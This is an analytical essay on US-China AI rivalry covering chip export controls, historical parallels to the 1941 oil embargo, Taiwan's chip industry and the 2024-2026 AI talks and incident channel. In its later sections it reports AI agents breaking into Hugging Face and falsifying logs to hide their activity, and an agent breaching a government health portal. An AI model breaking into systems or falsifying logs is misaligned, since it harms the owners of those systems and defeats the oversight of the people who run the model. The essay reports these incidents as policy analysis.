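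China's low chip output is an even bigger problem for it than chip quality. Chris McGuire, a former American official working at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in late 2025 that the AI chips made that year by Huawei, China's leading designer, would provide about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. He expected this share to fall to about 2% by 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster.

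The gap between the two countries' AI models is much smaller. In January 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap had ranged from four to 14 months.

China has kept up partly by using foreign chips. Its companies stockpiled them before each rule took effect, bought versions Nvidia designed for China, smuggled others and rented the rest. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad could account for a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies built their latest models on banned Blackwell chips. Chinese developers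 have also become very good at getting more out of each chip, and they can learn from published American research.

Epoch's figure does not show that the controls have failed, because China was already behind in 2022 and nobody knows how far it would have come with free access to chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. The controls probably slow Chinese developers, but it is hard to tell by how much because China and the United States differ in many other ways.

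If China's computing power doubles every year, losing a quarter of it to the November rule would set growth back about five months, and losing a third would set it back seven. These are upper limits, because some data centres will get licences or evade the rule, and Chinese companies will replace some of the lost capacity. The delay to AI models would also be shorter if developers find ways to use less computing power.

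### What a longer lead could buy

The strongest argument that the controls promote peace is that they could lengthen the American lead, part of which Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety work. Restricting chips may also protect a lead better than secrecy does. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, but whoever steals a model still needs enough computing power to run it.

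Export controls do not make the leader slow down. The American companies best placed to use a longer lead for safety also compete with each other. In the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, a wide gap can make the leader careful while the laggard races anyway, so controls might lead American companies to be more cautious and Chinese companies to rush.

Washington could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for an agreement. It could stop supplying chips if China broke the agreement, whereas in 1946 it could not have taken back a nuclear secret after sharing it. China would therefore have a continuing reason to comply, which a threat of sabotage does not provide. Enforcing the controls also creates records that could later help to verify an agreement. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use,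 according to The Vanguard USA.

This depends on China wanting the chips and believing that they will keep coming. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry. Chinese officials had already discouraged companies from buying the H20. Washington banned that chip in April and allowed it in July, which gives China good reason not to build its industry around the next one. Doubt about future supply may not be the whole explanation, because Beijing was promoting domestic chips well before 2022 and may accept worse ones for a while to protect the companies that make them.

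### Copeland on trade and war

Liberals argue that trade restrains states from going to war, while many realists argue that a state which depends on foreign goods is vulnerable and may go to war to secure them. Dale Copeland, who traces the July 1914 crisis to German fears of decline, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that either can be right, depending on what leaders expect of future trade. In his account, dependence restrains leaders who expect trade to continue, but it makes those who expect to be cut off fear decline, and war may then look better to them than waiting.

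B is the value of trade to a state, C is the cost of losing trade it has come to rely on, and p is the chance that trade continues. Peace is then worth pB − (1 − p)C. The table uses assumed values of B = 4 and C = 6 for a heavily dependent state, B = 2 and C = 3 for a less dependent one, and −3 for war in both cases.

| Chance that trade continues | Value of peace, heavy dependence | Value of peace, light dependence |
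|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 50% | −1 | −0.5 |
| 20% | −4 | −2 |

The heavily dependent state has more to lose from war while it expects trade to continue. But it is also the only state that prefers to fight when trade seems likely to collapse, which with these numbers means once it thinks the chance of continued trade is below 30%.

The theory implies that the intentions China reads into the controls matter as much as the chips it loses. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reports that Beijing describes the controls as "containment" and the product of a "cold war mentality". This language is partly propaganda, but a Chinese official who compared the rules of 2022, 2023 and November 2026 could reasonably conclude that restrictions usually come back. Becoming self-sufficient would make China less afraid of an embargo and give it less to lose by breaking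 with the West.

### Oil in 1941

Japan in 1941 is Copeland's most famous case. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, which restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal in 1940. In July 1941, when Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and by August oil shipments had stopped. Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined the embargo. Japan had less than two years' supply of oil, and its navy warned that every month of negotiation used up fuel it would need in a war. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and moved south to take the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

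Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to stop all oil exports to Japan in 1941. Jonathan Utley argued that Roosevelt wanted to keep some oil flowing, but that officials led by Dean Acheson refused to release the frozen Japanese funds needed to pay for it. Waldo Heinrichs thought Roosevelt's hard line was deliberate, and partly meant to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union, which Germany had just invaded. If Utley is right, the United States imposed a full oil embargo without a clear presidential decision. Officials can likewise turn a system of case-by-case chip licences into a ban by approving none.

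Scholars also disagree about how much the embargo caused the war. Japan's leaders had approved a southward advance on 2 July, before the freeze, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Japan could also have regained its oil supply by giving up its conquests. On one view, Japanese ambitions had already made war likely, and the embargo determined when it began. Copeland replies that those ambitions grew out of fear for Japan's access to markets and raw materials, which had been worsening since the trade barriers of the early 1930s.

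In November 1941 the State Department considered easing the pressure on Japan and drafted a three-month deal that would have exchanged some oil for a Japanese withdrawal from southern Indochina. The secretary of state, Cordell Hull, dropped it after China objected and Britain expressed doubts, and asked Japan to leave China as well. Copeland's theory suggests that the smaller offer might have delayed the war. The case seems to support his explanation of why Japan fought in 1941 and not later, but to give weaker support to his explanation of why Japan was expanding at all.

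Chips differ from oil in ways that make the present less dangerous than 1941. Japan's fleet would have stopped moving once it had burned its oil. Chips last for years, so a country that loses access to new ones keeps the computing power it has and adds to it more slowly. The oil embargo was nearly total, whereas the United States has offered China the H200, and China can make some chips itself. Japan could also hope to capture oil wells and pump from them, but an army that captured TSMC's plants would need ASML's engineers, Japanese chemicals and American software to keep them running, and would get none of them. China can retaliate without fighting by restricting rare earth exports, and nuclear weapons make war with the United States far more dangerous than it looked to Tokyo.

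Japanese leaders thought their position would be hopeless in two years. Chinese leaders might reason from a similar deadline if they came to believe that the AI race would be decided by 2030 and that the controls would make them lose it.

### Taiwan's shield

Unlike Japan's oil, most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. Taiwan's TSMC took about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in late 2025, according to the research company TrendForce. Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's association put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at 69% in 2022, with South Korea making the rest. That estimate, which is lower than the 90% often given, counts all processors and similar chips with features of less than 10 nanometres. Taiwan's share is higher for the newest chips and for those used in AI.

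In a 2001 book, the journalist Craig Addison called Taiwan's chip industry its "silicon shield". He argued that China would not attack the source of chips its factories depended on, and that the United States would defend Taiwan to protect its own supply. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of the world's annual output.

American policy is weakening Taiwan's "silicon shield", the protection it is thought to get from both China and the United States depending on its chips. Export controls stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, although China still buys huge numbers of other chips from Taiwan. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona, where it plans to invest at least $165 billion. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, proposed that the United States make at home half of the chips it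 needs from Taiwan. Taiwan's government refused, and many Taiwanese worry that such a shift would make their country matter less to Washington.

Taiwan's chip industry may never have done much to deter a Chinese attack. China claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC existed, and its government might attack if it saw the island moving towards formal independence, even if war disrupted the supply of chips. That disruption is one of many deterrents, along with sanctions, the difficulty of crossing the strait and the risk of nuclear war.

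### Stopping everyone's chips

If advanced AI brings lasting power, a country that is losing the race to build it might gain by stopping the supply of advanced chips for everyone. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made this argument against strict export controls in 2025. China has a reason to keep TSMC running while it depends on the company's chips, but if it can't get them and its rival is using them to build superintelligence, it has a reason to want TSMC shut down.

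A simple example illustrates the effect of the controls. In each row below, the United States gets 100 units of new AI chips a year, 80 of them from Taiwan. China makes 10 units at home and gets the rest from Taiwan, by buying or renting.

| Controls | China's yearly supply | American advantage now | American advantage if Taiwan stops | China's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1.7 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 50 |
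| Leaky | 20 | 5 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 10 |
| Watertight | 10 | 10 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 0 |

If Taiwan's chip production stopped, China would lose most of its chips and fall further behind in a world without export controls. Under perfect controls, it would lose none, and the American advantage in new chips would shrink from 10:1 to 2:1. By this reasoning, each loophole Washington closes in the controls, including the one for rented chips, makes Taiwan's factories worth less to Beijing.

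China could stop production without invading. Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy and stores less than two weeks of natural gas, so a blockade could shut the plants down. In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan deter an invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants if Chinese forces landed. The threat might deter a government that wants the plants, but it would give a government that wants its rival to lose them a reason to invade.

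The example leaves out the chips already in use. If the United States had 300 units installed and China 30, a year without Taiwan would reduce the American advantage only from 10 to one to 8 to one. A blockade would therefore have to last for years to close the gap, and China would face sanctions and a constant danger of war during that time. A blockade makes sense as a way to win an AI race only if Chinese leaders think that the race will last that long and that losing it would be worse than the sanctions and the danger of war. Little public evidence suggests that they do. China's plans emphasize using AI more than reaching superintelligence, and its models are only months behind American ones.

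China's incentive to stop Taiwan's factories may also fade. Boston Consulting Group and the industry association expected Taiwan's share of advanced production to fall to 47% by 2032 and the American share to rise from zero to 28%. Stopping the factories would no longer hold the United States back once it can make enough AI chips at home. Until then, a Chinese government that reasoned this way would see its opportunity shrink each year, as Moltke did when Russia was rearming.

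## US-China talks on AI, 2024-2026

In September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later met in Shenzhen, three days after the Commerce Department moved to restrict the chips that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but China published no such commitment. Neither government has accepted limits on the AI it may build.

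### Geneva and Lima

At a meeting in San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. Officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. China also wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules, which would give more weight to the developing countries whose support it seeks.

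In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this, but they signed no treaty and proposed no way to check compliance. The United States gave up nothing, because it had adopted the same policy in 2022. China may have given up nothing either, but it does not endorse every statement that sounds harmless. Two months earlier, it had declined to endorse a document on military AI that about 60 countries supported in Seoul.

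The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It still allows an AI system to interpret warnings of an attack, choose targets or advise a president to launch.

The Geneva talks had no second round. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

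### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". They use the phrase for the whole relationship, not just nuclear forces. Xiao reports that they also agreed to start an AI dialogue. Beijing confirmed this soon afterwards. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries feared misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs.

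In July, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The American side proposed a channel for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents, and Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on creating it. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, included only one sentence on AI in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), saying that the talks had covered it.

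At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that China and the United States were both AI powers and should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He also called for continued dialogue, joint efforts against misuse, and human control of the technology, according to Xinhua's report of the meeting, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). The remark about guarding against each other was probably aimed at the chip controls. Washington wants to discuss accidents while keeping China behind, but Beijing presents that effort to hold it back as part of the problem.

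The two governments then published nearly identical commitments under different names. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

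The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. The term itself matters little, but the difference between the two accounts is a reason to be cautious about agreements that only one government reports.

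Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open up its technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than Epoch AI's estimate of about seven months.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on television on 20 November, the day after the meeting. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an operation. The Straits Times reports a third version, in which he said that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved.

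China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement with Trump, and does not mention military decisions.

Xi's formula and Bessent's overlap less than they seem to. If a general ordered a swarm of autonomous drones to attack and the drones chose their own targets, the attack would meet Bessent's requirement that a human launch the operation, but Xi might say that humans had lost control of it. A civilian AI system that escaped from its developer would violate Xi's principle, but Bessent's would not cover it.

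Neither government has published a signed text. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that at least some minimal limits would be valuable. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI* (張, 2026) reports that when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

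China may well accept the principle, since it accepted a narrower version in Lima. It may have left the matter out because Bessent described a general conversation as an agreement, or because its armed forces do not want to be held to his wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. A requirement for human involvement would matter most to a force with that aim. But commanders under pressure could satisfy it by approving whatever the machine recommended.

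The American armed forces are moving in the same direction. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The plans are compatible with Bessent's promise if people still order the operations, so the promise requires little.

### The meeting with Putin

Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen later that day. Their meeting was the first between leaders on nuclear arms control since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February. Their "Declaration toward Peace" contained no reductions and no timetable for negotiations, according to *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026). AI was not among its main points. The declaration endorsed reform of the United Nations, more production of refined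 petroleum and legal immunity for state officials. It also repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

Xi proposed that China, the United States and Russia hold regular high-level exchanges and set up a crisis communication mechanism. Kang also reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still wants the United States and Russia, which each have more than 5,000 warheads, to make deep cuts before it accepts limits on its own arsenal of more than 600. China may find crisis communication easier to accept than arms control because arms control could freeze its forces at a lower level than theirs.

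### What the promises leave open

| Commitment | Who has published it | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, Lima 2024 | Both governments | The role of AI in warning, planning and advice |
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits, September 2026 | Both governments | The agenda and what would follow from it |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Both governments | Which incidents count, who answers and what each side shares |
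| Human involvement in military decisions, Shenzhen 2026 | American officials, orally | "Major", "involved", and whether China agrees |

None of these commitments limits AI development, eases the chip controls or lets either side verify what the other is doing. The dialogue was due to meet in November, but Xinhua's report on Shenzhen does not mention a separate round of talks.

The incident channel is the most practical of the four, but its value depends on details the governments have not published. Experts who spoke to VOA had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an alert whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

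The Hugging Face attack would have triggered an alert under Triolo's rule, because the agents broke into an American platform, but probably not under Chan's. Triolo's rule would not have covered the Australian breach, which happened in neither the United States nor China. A low threshold could produce so many alerts that officials stopped reading them, while a high one would exclude the small failures that the two sides could learn from most safely.

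Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. She told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, both leaders should hear of it quickly. That would require someone on duty at any hour with the authority to wake a president. So far, finance and trade officials have done much of the negotiating, and they are not an obvious choice for that role.

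The governments also can't report incidents they don't know about. Triolo points out that both would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. OpenAI reported in August that it had discovered on 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face attack ended, that its agents were probably behind it. If the target had been Chinese, the US government might have sincerely denied American involvement during that week.

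### What a phone call can prove

The Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao is deputy director, warns that a rival could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. A channel would help only if the victim had reason to believe the other government's explanation, because a government that had ordered an attack would also claim that an AI agent had escaped.

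Suppose an AI system in China shuts down an American hospital network, and Washington sees a 30% chance that Beijing ordered it. If Beijing would be equally likely to deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty, a denial leaves the estimate at 30%. Now suppose Beijing could also provide technical evidence, such as the system's records and access to its developer. An innocent government would provide convincing evidence 90% of the time, and a guilty one could fake it 10% of the time. If Beijing provides convincing evidence, the chance that it ordered the shutdown falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.63), or about 4.5%.

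If Beijing does not provide the evidence, the chance that it is guilty rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. The channel therefore makes silence more suspicious. This would be dangerous if Washington overestimated how much Beijing knew. If Chinese companies told their government about only half of such accidents in time, an innocent Beijing would fail to provide the evidence 55% of the time, and Washington would then treat it as probably guilty.

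Such evidence could also expose secrets, because records of how an agent escaped might reveal how its developer trained it or which weaknesses it exploited. The same conflict between transparency and security, on a larger scale, makes arms control difficult. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An honest government might also pass on false records, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs.

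Even a trusted channel would only help to prevent wars that start from a misunderstanding. It would not solve a commitment problem.

### The hotline and the rules at sea

Journalists have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Moscow broadcast one of its last messages on the radio to save time. The two governments signed a memorandum agreeing to set up the link in June 1963, with an annex on the cables, the equipment and the language of the messages, and the link opened that August.

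During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the US-Soviet hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to the area only to help the ship. Soviet forces could see the aircraft for themselves, which made the message easier to believe. An AI incident may give the other side nothing comparable to observe.

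The vagueness of the AI channel after two months is not a sign that it will fail. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, they did not define which events required a message either. They partly filled that gap in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Unlike the AI channel, however, the hotline began with a signed text and specified equipment.

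The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 went further by setting rules for naval officers. American and Soviet ships had been following each other closely and sometimes colliding. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, signal dangerous manoeuvres and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. The navies met each year to review complaints, and serious incidents became less frequent.

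That agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail, so neither side had to give up an advantage. Rules for AI agents could work the same way. The United States and China might ban tests of hacking agents on internet-connected systems, require a way to shut agents down, or exclude hospitals and nuclear command networks from any AI operation. These rules would do more than a hotline to prevent accidents, and would not require the two countries to agree on who should lead in AI.

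Rules for AI agents would be harder to enforce than the rules at sea. A captain could see whether the other ship was keeping its distance, and both navies controlled their own crews. An AI agent does not show which country it comes from, and its developer is usually a private company. The annual naval meetings are easier to copy. Engineers who had investigated an incident could compare findings without waiting for a summit, and Triolo expects the AI channel to need dedicated technical staff.

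### Will Beijing answer?

China has repeatedly closed or ignored crisis lines when relations were at their worst. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023 it refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China's defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere to talk.

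Chinese officials have given a reason for this beyond protest. In March 2023, Foreign Minister Qin Gang said that no guardrails could prevent a crash if the United States kept speeding down the wrong path. On this view, a reliable crisis line makes it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast, where Beijing does not want them. The same reasoning could apply to AI, because an incident channel might make an American race for superintelligence look more responsible without slowing it.

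China has sometimes communicated with the United States about military risks. When General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack, his counterpart took both calls. China also notified the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Both governments could prepare for these exchanges. AI accidents would be sudden, however, and China has been least responsive after sudden incidents, perhaps because its officials could not speak until the party leadership had decided what to say.

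There are some signs of change. Xinhua reported in September that the two countries' armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and Xi himself proposed the mechanism with Russia. But a memorandum would not end Beijing's habit of withholding talks as punishment. Beijing might be less tempted to suspend a channel run by engineers than one between defence ministers, because doing so would send a weaker political message.

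### Why the talks resumed

Concern about terrorists and criminals is a more likely reason for the renewed cooperation than AI agents breaking into other people's systems. Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, so that attack cannot have caused the decision to talk. It may well explain why the general dialogue about risks had turned into a proposal for an incident channel by September.

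American officials do not always describe that danger as shared. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. His claim about the source of attacks is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face attack, which involved American models. If he believes that claim, he has a reason to want alerts from China but little reason to expect that Americans will have to send any.

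Trade is another possible explanation for the AI talks. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI during economic negotiations, and the September package combined AI with tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. AI talks may have been an easy way to make a tariff deal look like wider cooperation. Yet the truce of October 2025 had lasted more than six months before the leaders agreed to a dialogue on AI. The truce probably allowed the two governments to cooperate but didn't cause them to choose AI as the subject.

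Chinese officials emphasise diplomacy between Xi and Trump themselves. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, called it the anchor of the relationship and counted three meetings and five telephone calls between Trump's return to office and late September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, published in a Chinese state media supplement. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thinks Beijing attributed the November chip rule to divisions within Trump's administration and wanted to preserve its relationship with the president.

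The main AI announcements all followed meetings between leaders, but friendship between the leaders may not be the reason. Biden and Xi also reached agreements on AI at summits without any public show of friendship. The summits themselves may have prompted the agreements, because officials have to find something for their presidents to announce.

Before the Washington summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was winning, and pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). But the decision to talk came before both these partnerships and the Hugging Face attack, so neither can have prompted it.

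The most sceptical view is that neither government gave up anything by making its promises. The Shenzhen understanding fits this view best, because it has no text, no definitions and no agreed Chinese account. The September channel fits it less well, because a government that used the channel would be admitting a failure to a rival. But that would happen only if there were an incident to report, and the government could still choose not to report it.

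A mixture of these explanations seems most likely. Summits explain when the governments made announcements, and the agent incidents probably explain why they settled on a channel. They could agree on it while the chip dispute grew worse because it required little of either side. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear, VOA reports. At a council panel, he said that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

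The explanations make different predictions about what comes next.

| Explanation | If the trade truce collapses | After the next serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | The channel survives | Officials use it and agree on clearer rules |
| Trade | China or the United States suspends the talks | Officials respond only if trade talks are going well |
| Leaders' diplomacy | The talks survive while Trump and Xi get on | The presidents speak, but officials wait for instructions |
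| Promises that cost nothing | Both sides keep issuing statements | The government responsible stays silent or denies everything |

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November chip rule, but Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety three days later. This counts slightly against the idea that Beijing will abandon AI talks whenever Washington tightens its controls. The evidence is weak because the truce was still in force and talking about safety required no concession.

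Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If they named the officials who will answer calls on the channel and the incidents they must report, that would be some evidence that the danger matters to them. How the two governments handled an incident during a trade war would be better evidence, especially if the government whose company was at fault called first.
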